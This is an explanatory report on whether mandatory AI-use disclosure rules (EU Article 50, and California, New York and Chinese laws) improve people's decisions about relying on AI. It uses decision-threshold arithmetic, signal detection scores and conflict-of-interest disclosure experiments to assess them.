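# Do mandatory AI-use disclosure rules improve decisions about when to rely on AI?

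## What do AI-use disclosure rules require, and what would count as success?

An AI-use disclosure rule is a binding requirement to say that someone used artificial intelligence (AI), to label what the AI produced, or to certify how people handled its output. Legislatures, courts, scientific journals and online platforms have all adopted such rules, most of them since 2023, as AI-made text and images became cheap to produce and hard to recognize. Readers, viewers and users who see a disclosure must then decide what to do with the material, and it is far from obvious whether the disclosure improves their decisions.

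A judge in California might read a brief that cites twelve earlier cases and ends with a statement that the lawyer drafted it with a generative AI tool. Such statements should soon be common in the state. The California Courts Newsroom reported in *Use AI?* (2026) that a bill called SB 574 requires lawyers to disclose generative AI use in the documents they submit to a court. The Governor of California announced on 30 September, in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), that he had signed the new law on lawyers' use of AI. The judge's choice to rely on the twelve cases as cited, look them up first, or set them aside is a reliance decision. AI tools sometimes invent cases, so the disclosure is useful to the judge, but it doesn't show which cases, if any, are invented or whether the lawyer checked them.

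### Four kinds of rule

AI-use disclosure rules differ in who must disclose what, and to whom. An AI label is a visible mark on an item, such as a picture, video or article, showing the audience that AI made or altered it. An AI notice is a statement to someone who is using an AI system, such as "this chatbot is AI" or "it can make mistakes". A professional's statement of use is a disclosure of AI use by a lawyer, doctor or author to the court, patient or journal that receives the work. A verification certificate is a signed statement that a person checked AI output before submitting it.

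Labels, statements of use and most legally required notices disclose where material came from, while a certificate describes what somebody did with it afterward. That is closer to what the judge wants to know, but the signer vouches only that a check took place, and a careless check can miss every error.

#### Labels on content

Platforms introduced AI labels before most governments did. TikTok launched a label for AI-generated posts in September 2023, and Google began requiring disclosure of synthetic content in election advertising that November, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*. The wording proved difficult. In May 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label, but soon applied it to genuine photographs that people had retouched with AI-assisted tools. Photographers complained, and within two months Meta renamed the label "AI info".

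China's labeling measures were the first of the four governments' rules described here to take effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them on 14 March 2025, effective 1 September 2025. Rijo writes that AI-generated images, audio and video must carry a visible label for people and another in the file's metadata for machines. The measures bind both the services that generate content and the platforms that distribute it.

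Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has required "deployers" to disclose certain uses of AI since 2 August 2026. Deployers are organizations and professionals who use an AI system under their own authority. Individuals who post for non-professional reasons are exempt, as are platforms that only host other people's content. Deployers must label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a meteorological institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media. Fines can reach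 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

A publisher need not label AI text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission reads this exemption strictly. The review must include at least fact-checking, a spell-check does not count, and the exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. So a publisher who does only what the law demands will label only the AI text that nobody competent has reviewed. A reader who knows this can infer from the label on the storm warning that no forecaster looked at it. Probably few readers know about the exemption, and the rest learn only that a machine was involved.

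New York's law is narrower. Since 9 June 2026, it has required advertisers to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer", a digitally created figure that appears as a real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each one after that. According to ABC News's *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026), the law exempts audio ads, ads that use AI only for translation, and ads for films, shows and games that themselves use synthetic performers throughout. Viewers can learn from the disclosure that a person in an ad is not real, but not whether the product works.

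#### Marks that nobody sees

Some transparency rules require nothing that the audience can see. Article 50 also requires "providers", the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark the output of their generative systems in a machine-readable way, such as with a watermark that software can detect. This is the only Article 50 duty with a later date. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A deployer must still label a deepfake visibly, even if the provider's system has already marked it.

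California has moved further toward hidden disclosure. From 2 August 2026, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) required companies whose generative systems had more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool, embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and give users the option of adding a visible label. Users never had to add the visible label, so anyone who wanted to deceive could leave it off. SB 1000, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect, removed the duty to offer it. The same act dropped the million-user threshold, so the law now covers almost anyone who makes a generative system available to the public in California, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains.

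The remaining provisions require a hidden record of the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Anyone can read that record by uploading a file or pasting a link into a free tool. In the text of SB 1000, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), the legislature finds that conflicting visible and hidden information about where content came from damages trust. That concern is reasonable, but a Californian who scrolls past a fake photograph won't see any disclosure under these provisions unless a platform reads the hidden record and turns it into a label. Without that label, the provisions only make checking easier for people who are already suspicious.

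#### Notices to people using a chatbot

Article 50 requires providers of chatbots, voice assistants and other interactive systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with no grace period for existing systems. Providers can meet it with a banner such as "You are interacting with an AI system", but not with a sentence buried in the terms and conditions. The Commission expects a single prominent notice before the first exchange to be enough in most cases, with periodic reminders where the risks are higher, as with health or financial advice and AI companions. It also asks providers to keep notices proportionate, because people stop noticing banners that appear everywhere. Karen Massin, speaking for Google, warned that the added complexity might confuse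 the people the rules are meant to help, according to TechSpot's *EU will require companies to label AI-generated content starting Sunday* (2026).

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, the default date for the bills in DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025). As first enacted, it required operators to give a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable user might take it for a human, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. Lawmakers have since decided that notices were not enough for children. Two laws signed on 10 September 2026 amend SB 243, and the larger, SB 1119, adds risk assessments, age verification and independent safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). It also allows a child who suffers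 actual harm, or the child's parent, to sue, which none of the session's other AI and privacy bills does, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

The Commission says the EU notice is meant to enable people to make informed decisions about a system's outputs, "to avoid overreliance on such systems", and to calibrate their trust. But the provider only has to tell people that they are interacting with a machine, which anyone who opens a chatbot on purpose already knows. Users still have to work out for themselves that a particular answer may be wrong.

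#### Statements and certificates from professionals

SB 574 treats disclosing AI use and checking AI output as separate duties, and it imposes both. Lawyers must disclose AI use in their filings and take "reasonable steps" to verify everything the AI generated, including case citations, according to Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* California lawyers have long certified any paper they present to a court, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill, whether the words came from an AI tool, a junior colleague or the lawyer. Some courts elsewhere ask for a further signature specifically about AI.

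### Skepticism, verification and reliance

The word "trust" often covers several things that need to be separated to judge whether disclosure rules help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people who use AI systems to get something done, and divides what happens into three parts. Skepticism is recognizing that an item in the AI's output may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the item against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is whether the item affects what the person decides.

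In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though its website had the correct information elsewhere. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's chatbot whether she can claim a discount after she has flown. The chatbot says yes, but the airline's policy doesn't allow it.

She might read the notice "this assistant can make mistakes", agree with it, and book anyway because the fare expires in ten minutes. She became more skeptical, but her decision didn't change. Or she might open the airline's policy page, read the wrong paragraph, about cancellations, see nothing to worry her, and book with more confidence than before. She checked the answer but is no better off. Or she might find the right paragraph, see that it contradicts the chatbot, decide that the chatbot is probably more up to date, and book. In this case skepticism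 and verification both increased, but reliance stayed the same.

Reliance can also change without any checking. If the passenger has resolved never to believe chatbots, she will rightly ignore this answer, but she will also ignore the next one, which correctly tells her that she may bring a second bag. She avoids overreliance, which is acting on wrong information, but her distrust also leads to underreliance, which is rejecting correct information.

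Someone with better judgment about which answers to trust can make both errors less often, relying on AI when it is wrong and doubting it when it is right. Reducing one error necessarily increases the other only when someone's general level of trust changes but their judgment does not. For example, a passenger can reduce both errors by learning to look up anything involving money and to accept the chatbot's answers about baggage. Judging answers by how fluent they sound can increase both.

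Most research has looked at only one end of this chain. Blanchard and colleagues classify 18 studies by what they examine. All 18 examine reliance, six examine verification, and two examine skepticism. This matters for policy because a warning can leave reliance unchanged for different reasons. People may not have noticed the warning, in which case a larger one might help. They may have noticed it but had no quick way to check, in which case they need a link to the source and a larger warning wouldn't help. Or they may have checked and missed the error. A study that records only the final decision can't show which of these happened.

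### The test

A disclosure rule improves reliance if people reject more wrong items without rejecting as many right ones, at a reasonable cost in checking.

A hypothetical example shows why each part of that sentence is needed. A law clerk receives 100 case citations from briefs that carry an AI statement, of which 80 are accurate and 20 are wrong. The clerk doesn't have time to look them all up, and the statement might affect what happens next in three ways.

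| Effect of the AI statement on the clerk | Wrong citations rejected (of 20) | Right citations rejected (of 80) | Citations looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the clerk accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General suspicion: the clerk rejects one in ten at random | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Targeted checking: the clerk looks up the 25 that seem oddest | 15 | 1 | 25 |

A study that counted only overreliance would score general suspicion as a success, since the clerk now acts on 18 wrong citations where it used to be 20. But the clerk has thrown out eight good ones to get there, and the number of citations handled correctly has fallen from 80 to 74. The clerk trusts everything a little less and is no better at telling good from bad. That ability to tell right items from wrong ones is called discrimination, and it is what improves in the bottom row, where the clerk handles 94 citations correctly. (The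 one good citation lost there is a real case that the clerk failed to find in the database.)

The improvement requires 25 lookups. That is probably worthwhile for a court, but it would be absurd for someone scrolling through several hundred posts on a phone, and a rule that depends on people checking at that rate will not work there. Disclosure also may not lead people to check more. A clerk who used to look up odd citations might stop once a lawyer has signed a certificate, which would reverse the change shown in the table, with fewer lookups and worse decisions.

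The test depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable" and on the assumption that the two errors matter equally. If one invented precedent could send somebody to prison, while losing a good citation only weakens a paragraph, then even the randomly suspicious clerk might be an improvement. For a weather service, the weights could easily be reversed, since people who ignore a correct storm warning because of its label may come to more harm than people who believe a false one. Applying either set of weights requires first counting each kind of error.

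Disclosure rules also serve aims that the test does not measure. One is a right to know, since many people want to be told when they are talking to a machine even if it doesn't change what they do. The Commission lists personal autonomy and human dignity among the values behind Article 50. The same article requires organizations to tell people when an emotion-recognition system is operating on them. That notice protects privacy, but the person reading it has no answer to accept or reject. Another aim is accountability, because a lawyer who has signed a statement finds it harder to blame the software later. The Commission also hopes to reduce impersonation and fraud, and a hidden watermark might deter a forger or help an investigator even if ordinary viewers never look for it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the biggest supporter of New York's law, and Governor Kathy Hochul defended the law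 partly as a matter of respect for the state's creative workforce.

A rule could therefore fail the test and still be worth keeping. New York's rule might not help shoppers judge shampoo any better, but actors would still have reason to want it. The EU's chatbot notice is harder to defend this way because the Commission lists preventing overreliance among the notice's purposes.

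## When should knowing that AI was used change a decision?

A disclosure can pass the test above only if knowing that AI was used gives the reader a reason to act differently, and often it doesn't. A judge who looks up every citation in every brief will look up these twelve with or without the lawyer's statement, and somebody scrolling through strangers' holiday photos won't check any of them either way. Disclosure can help only people who could reasonably decide either way about checking, and simple arithmetic shows how small that group can be.

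### The checking threshold

A check takes time whether or not it finds anything, and it pays off only when the item is wrong. A reader should therefore check an item when:

*chance of error × loss avoided by catching the error > cost of checking*

The checking threshold is the error rate at which a check saves as much time on average as it takes. If a check takes 1 unit of the reader's time and catching an error saves 15, the threshold is 1/15, or about 6.7%. If a document has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check saves 1.5 units on average, so the reader should check. At 5%, it saves only 0.75 units on average, so the reader does better to accept the document unchecked.

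Doctors face a similar choice with diagnostic tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is in between.

A test can therefore be informative and still useless. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter published by the National Academies, gives the example of a patient whose chest pain is typical of heart disease. Before any test, the chance of coronary artery disease is 90%. An abnormal exercise test raises it to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would begin treatment at 76% anyway, so neither result changes what they do.

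If AI-written documents are wrong more often than others, a label raises the reader's estimate of the chance of error, and the absence of a label lowers it. The label has value only if, for some documents, this shift is large enough to change whether the reader relies on them.

### A hundred documents

Suppose a reader receives 100 documents. AI wrote 60, of which six (10%) are wrong, and people wrote 40, of which two (5%) are wrong. As before, a check costs 1 unit, always finds the error if there is one, and saves 15 units when it does.

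Without labels, the reader must treat every document as having an 8% chance of being wrong. That is above the threshold, so the reader checks all 100, catches all eight errors, and gains 8 × 15 − 100 = 20 units compared with checking nothing. With accurate labels, the reader checks only the 60 AI documents, catches six errors, and gains 6 × 15 − 60 = 30 units. The reader misses two errors, but finding them would have taken 40 checks and saved only 30 units. The labels are therefore worth 10 units, all from letting the reader skip those checks.

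If writers disclose only half of the AI documents, the 30 labeled documents contain three errors. The 70 unlabeled documents, of which 30 are AI and 40 are human, contain five errors, a rate of 7.1%. A reader who allows for the missing labels checks everything, because that rate is still above the threshold, and gains 20, the same as with no rule. A reader who assumes every unlabeled document is human-written checks only the labeled 30 and gains 3 × 15 − 30 = 15.

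| Situation | Documents checked | Errors caught | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 100 | 8 | 20 |
| Accurate labels | 60 | 6 | 30 |
| Half of AI use undisclosed, reader allows for it | 100 | 8 | 20 |
| Half of AI use undisclosed, reader trusts missing labels | 30 | 3 | 15 |

A reader who trusts content more because it has no AI label would be better off without the rule. Real readers may well do this, since *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

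Each undisclosed document reduces the label's value by half a unit, so the value reaches zero when 20 of the 60 are undisclosed. In this example, a careful reader benefits from the rule only if more than two-thirds of AI use is disclosed. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, but partial compliance can eliminate a label's value with many other numbers too.

### When even an accurate label is worth nothing

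If every writer complies but AI and human documents are both wrong 8% of the time, the label correctly identifies what AI wrote but gives no information about errors. The reader therefore checks everything and gains 20, as before. The label also leaves the decision unchanged if 10% of AI documents and 7% of human ones are wrong, because both rates are above the threshold and the reader still checks everything. If AI documents are the more accurate ones, a label could still be useful, but the reader should then check the documents without it, whereas people expect a warning to mark the documents that need checking.

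A label also loses its value when nearly every document carries it. If the error rates are again 10% and 5% but AI writes 95 of the 100 documents, the label lets the reader skip only five checks. Each skipped check saves 1 unit but loses 0.75 units of benefit from catching errors, so the label is worth 1.25 units in total. If AI writes all 100, the label is worth nothing. Its value peaks at nearly 17 units when AI writes a third of the documents, because the average error rate is then exactly at the threshold and a reader without the label gains nothing from checking.

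Whether the label should change a decision depends on the stakes as well as the mix. In the original example, the label changes the reader's estimate of the chance of an error from 8% to either 10% or 5%. That can change the decision only if the reader's threshold for checking lies between 5% and 10%, which means an error is between 10 and 20 times as bad as having to check. If an error is 30 times as bad, the reader should check every document, and if it is five times as bad, the reader should check none.

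When a check is unreliable, very high stakes can make it pointless too. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act on stored information, proves that checking is worthless outside a middle range of stakes. For an item with a 10% chance of being wrong and a check that is right 90% of the time, the paper's formulas imply that checking can help only if acting on a wrong item does between 2 and 82 times as much harm as not acting. Below that range, it's better to act even if the item fails the check. Above it, even an item that passes has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, which is too high to justify acting, so it's better to set the item aside without checking.

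Doctors measure how much a test result should change their minds with the likelihood ratio, which is how common the result is among people with the disease divided by how common it is among people without it. For an abnormal exercise test, this is 70% divided by 15%, or about 4.7. In the 100-document example, the AI label appears on six of the eight wrong documents (75%) and 54 of the 92 right ones (59%), a ratio of only 1.3. The label is therefore very weak evidence that a document is wrong, even though it identifies perfectly which documents AI wrote. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) criticizes labeling policy for treating a mark of origin as a proxy for accuracy.

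### Better judgment or less trust

If a label changes what readers accept, researchers can use signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, to tell whether readers have become better at distinguishing reliable content from unreliable content or just less trusting in general.

It starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of right items that a reader accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong items that the reader accepts. Two scores follow:

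*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The score d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination and is zero for someone who accepts wrong items as readily as right ones. The score c measures bias and is negative for people inclined to accept items and positive for people inclined to reject them.

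In another invented example, a reader sees 100 right items and 100 wrong ones.

| Reader | Right items accepted (of 100) | Wrong items accepted (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before labels | 84 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Uniform fall in trust | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Better discrimination | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |

After the uniform fall in trust, the reader accepts 19 fewer wrong items but also 15 fewer right ones. Total correct decisions rise slightly, from 134 to 138 out of 200, so a researcher who measured only accuracy might conclude that the label worked. But that gain depends on half the items being wrong. In the pile of 100 documents, where only eight were wrong, the same fall in trust would cut correct decisions from 81 to 69, because there are many more right documents to reject.

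If an experiment paired every true post with a human-made image and every false post with an AI-made one, anyone who disbelieved every post labeled as AI would appear to have excellent judgment. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), an experiment on labels for social media images, avoided this by including true and false claims with both kinds of image. Participants who saw no labels had an average d′, a measure of how well they told true claims from false ones, of 0.47. An unbiased reader would get that score by accepting about 59% of true claims and 41% of false ones, so there was plenty of room to improve.

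*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course that taught analysts to spot AI-generated images. Their ability to tell AI images from real ones, measured by d′, rose by 0.36. The training session showed them 50 AI images and only seven real ones, which could have taught them to answer "AI" more often, but the shift in bias was small and not statistically significant. With an accurate label, analysts would know whether an image was AI-generated without any training, but they would still have to work out whether what it appears to show is true.

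Whether a general loss of trust in AI does harm depends on how much people trusted it to begin with. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 datasets in which people made judgments with AI advice, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the advice contradicted a person's own view, people adopted it in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages imply that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong (d′ of about 0.43) and strongly inclined to ignore the AI (c of about 0.63). People ended up with the right answer in about 52% of these disagreements, but would have been right in about 62% if they had always adopted the AI's advice. A notice that made them more distrustful would probably have made their decisions worse.

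### Scoring appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice often use a different set of scores. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, who tested warnings and other aids on 400 people, had participants answer a question alone, see advice from a language model, and answer again. They scored only the cases in which the advice differed from the first answer, and sorted these into four outcomes:

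- PL: the person follows advice that improves the answer.
- NS: the person ignores advice that would have improved it (underreliance).
- PS: the person ignores advice that would not have improved it.
- NL: the person follows advice that doesn't improve it (overreliance).

Three scores follow from the counts:

*Relative LLM reliance (RLR) = PL / (PL + NS)*

*Relative self-reliance (RSR) = PS / (PS + NL)*

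*Appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) = RLR / (1 − RSR)*

RLR is the share of good advice that people follow, and RSR is the share of bad advice that they resist. ARR is the rate at which they follow good advice divided by the rate at which they follow bad advice, so a score of 1 means that the quality of the advice made no difference. On reasoning questions from a law school admission test, participants who saw plain advice with no warning had an RLR of 0.66 and an RSR of 0.44. They followed 66% of good advice and 56% of bad advice, so their ARR was about 1.18, barely better than if they had ignored the quality of the advice. (The paper's figure is 1.17, presumably because of rounding.)

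ARR can mislead when used to judge disclosure rules because it can rise when people merely become more suspicious. In the table of right and wrong items, the ratio is 84 / 50 = 1.68 before labels and 69 / 31 = 2.23 after the uniform fall in trust, even though d′ doesn't change. A higher ARR is convincing evidence for a disclosure rule only if RLR holds steady or rises too.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The usual definition of appropriate reliance counts following wrong advice as a failure even when following it was the best bet at the time. The reader with accurate labels, for example, skips the 40 human documents and so accepts two wrong ones. An item-by-item score counts these as two cases of overreliance, but the reader did nothing wrong, because finding the two errors was not worth checking all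 40 documents.

Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information. They divide any shortfall into a loss from relying on AI too much or too little overall, and a loss from failing to rely on it on the right occasions. Losses from checking documents can be divided the same way. A reader who has accurate labels but still checks all 100 documents gains 20 units instead of 30 because of the excess checking. A reader who checks 60 documents at random catches 4.8 errors on average and gains only 12 units, because they check the right number of documents but don't select the right ones. Telling the first reader to check less would help, but the second needs a better way to choose which documents to check.

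### What should work better than a label

In this model, information about quality should help more than knowing only that AI was used. If 20 of the 100 documents are flagged, whether or not AI was used, and those 20 contain six of the eight errors, checking only the flagged documents gains 6 × 15 − 20 = 70 units, compared with 30 for perfect AI labels. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that describe how content was made from labels that warn it may mislead. The warning is closer to what the reader needs, but somebody has to judge the content before attaching it, which is much harder than recording that a machine produced it.

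Making documents easier to check should help too. If each check takes 10% less effort, or 0.9 units instead of 1, a reader with no labels gains 8 × 15 − 90 = 30, the same as with perfect disclosure by every writer. If the effort falls by half, the reader gains 70, and AI labels no longer help because even the human documents are worth checking. A court might therefore help its judges more by requiring a working link to every cited case than by requiring a statement about AI.

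An easy check can also show which answers need a stronger one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy for verifying AI reasoning has two thresholds. It accepts answers that score above the upper threshold on the easy check, rejects those that score below the lower one, and uses the stronger check only for those in between. A second opinion can serve as the easy check. Berger and colleagues pooled data in which the AI was wrong in roughly 15% of the cases where an unaided person agreed with it and 38% of those where the person disagreed. They simulated a procedure that accepts the answer when the two agree and asks another person to break the tie when they don't. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice directly, and it needed the extra person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

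*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of giving people information about an AI system's quality. The 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy rating for each system. A low rating always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems also had high ratings.

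When three of the ten systems were bad, participants who saw the ratings got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten than those who saw none. With six bad systems, the gain was about 0.8. In both cases, participants improved by choosing better systems, and the number of decisions they handed over did not change significantly. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. A highly rated system then had only a 25% chance of being good, compared with 88% when three were bad.

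The experiment did not test an AI label on its own, since everyone already knew that the systems were AI. One group could tell with certainty which of the ten systems was the good one. These participants did far better than people who faced the same ten systems with less information. However, they handed over only 58% of their decisions, even though the good system was right 90% of the time and few of them could have matched that.

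## What happened when advisers and doctors had to disclose conflicts of interest?

Most of the arithmetic above depends on the assumptions that people write the same documents whether or not they have to label them, and that a careful reader can work out how much a label should matter. Research on conflicts of interest gives reason to doubt both. An adviser has a conflict of interest when her duty to a client is at odds with her own gain, as when a financial adviser earns a bonus for selling the fund she recommends. Regulators have often responded by making the adviser disclose the bonus and leaving the client to decide what to do about it, much as the judge in California must decide what to do about a lawyer's AI statement.

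### The coin jars

The best-known experiment on such disclosures is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the full procedure. The researchers paid 147 students to act as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins up close, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and handed one to each estimator, who then saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds and wrote down a guess. Nobody knew who had advised whom. Each group repeated this for six jars.

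Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, which gave them a reason to be honest. The others earned more the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value, from $1 for a guess at least 50 cents too high up to $5.50 for one more than $5 too high. For about half of these conflicted advisers, estimators read in large bold type under the suggestion that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was. The other half's estimators saw no such note.

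All the advisers also wrote down what they privately thought the jar was worth, and earned a bonus for being right. The difference between this estimate and the adviser's suggestion shows how much each adviser exaggerated. The jars' true values averaged $18.16.

| Average | Honest incentive, disclosed | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
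| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Adviser's exaggeration | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more than twice as much as they did when the estimator didn't know about their incentive. The difference was statistically significant.

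The estimators were somewhat warier with disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00 but widened the gap between suggestion and guess by only $2.47, and the change in the gap could have been chance. The estimators' errors grew by about 30%, which was statistically significant, and their pay fell by about a fifth, which was just short of significant. In the last three rounds, the experimenter announced each jar's true value after the guesses, but this feedback didn't help the estimators.

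The results are hard to interpret because students tended to underestimate the jars' contents, so inflated advice partly canceled out their own error. Estimators whose advisers had an undisclosed bias did about as well as those with honest advisers. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more scattered. An estimator who sensibly discounted suspicious advice could easily end up further from the truth.

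### House prices

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) moved the experiment to house prices, which people could judge better. In the version Cain describes, 261 people took part, and estimators guessed the sale prices of four Pittsburgh homes. The actual prices averaged about $190,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so advisers had a reputation to lose. Advisers also wrote out the disclosure by hand.

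Conflicted advisers suggested $236,138 on average when their incentive was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. Estimators who knew about the conflict subtracted about $25,600 from the advice, compared with $11,200 for those who didn't, and this time the difference was significant. But the larger discount didn't fully offset the advisers' extra exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict guessed about $8,400 higher, though that difference could be due to chance. They also earned 87 cents per house instead of $1.37, which was probably a real difference.

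Most of the damage seems to have come from the advisers' reaction. If advisers had left their suggestions alone and estimators had still taken off the extra $14,400, the average guess would have dropped from about $221,000 to about $207,000, which is a good deal closer to the truth. (This probably flatters the estimators, because some of the extra discount was presumably a response to how wild the suggestions had become.)

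People also seem to find it hard to ignore a number they have seen, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from a person who wanted them to estimate too high or too low, and others read that it was random. The students' estimates shifted strongly toward the figures, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

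### Why did advisers exaggerate more?

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect. An adviser who wants a guess of $20 and expects the estimator to take off $5 will suggest $25. The second is moral licensing, in which people feel free to behave worse after doing something that seems honest. The estimator has already been warned by the note, so misleading her starts to feel fair to the adviser.

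The 2011 paper tested each explanation separately, and *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarizes the results. Strategic reasoning moved advice in both directions. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected clients to dismiss advice that was too obviously inflated. The evidence for moral licensing was more consistent. Participants judged it less unethical to give deliberately misleading advice if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first, but that experiment did not test whether they would give such advice themselves.

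The two explanations suggest different remedies. Advisers who exaggerate strategically might stop if clients punished extreme advice. But if advisers feel that disclosing a conflict entitles them to give biased advice, they need a reminder that they still have a duty to the client, and a more prominent disclosure could make the problem worse.

### Following advice that people distrust

In the coin and house experiments, recipients failed to correct advice by the right amount. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found another problem, which is that disclosure can make people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, partly because they worry that refusing would signal distrust of the adviser.

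Researchers recruited passers-by in Pittsburgh and formed 120 pairs of strangers, each with an adviser and a chooser. The chooser picked one of two dice, A or B, and rolled it for a small prize such as a gift card or a chocolate bar. Die A had the better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Most advisers had a conflict of interest, because they got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked die B. The adviser handed over a form with both lists of prizes and a recommendation, then watched the chooser decide. Some conflicted advisers also had to write on the form that "it is in my interest that you choose die B".

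Choosers could see without the disclosure that die A was better. When advisers had a conflict, 42% of choosers picked die B without disclosure and 76% picked it with disclosure. Those who had read the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. Once both people know what the adviser stands to gain, the disclosure works like a request for a favor. Loewenstein and colleagues describe insinuation anxiety, a related fear that turning down the advice will look like an accusation of corruption.

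These choosers became more skeptical of the adviser, yet relied on the bad advice more. A researcher who asked them only whether they trusted the adviser would have concluded that disclosure was protecting them.

In the second experiment, which raised the top prize from $20 to $50, disclosure still increased the share choosing the worse die from 30% to 75%. Later experiments changed who made the disclosure and whether the adviser was watching.

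| What varied | Condition | Chose the worse die |
|---|---|---|
| Who disclosed | Adviser, in person | 77% |
| | Researchers' note, and the adviser knew about it | 60% |
| | Researchers' note, and the adviser didn't know | 43% |
| Privacy, with disclosure | First choice, in front of the adviser | 71% |
| | The same choosers, after the adviser had left | 41% |
| | Only choice, made in private | 42% |
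| Privacy, without disclosure | Choice in front of the adviser | 21% |
| | Choice made in private | 12% |

The pressure fell a lot when people chose in private, had a chance to reconsider, or learned about the conflict from somebody other than the adviser, but disclosure still didn't help them. Among people who chose in private, those who had read a disclosure were more than three times as likely to take the worse die as those who hadn't. Four of the six experiments included a group with no disclosure, and in all four, disclosure led more people to choose badly.

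The prizes were small, and a person might give up a gift card to please a stranger and yet refuse an operation. But the choosers had known their advisers for only a few minutes, whereas a patient may want to protect a friendly relationship with a doctor built over years.

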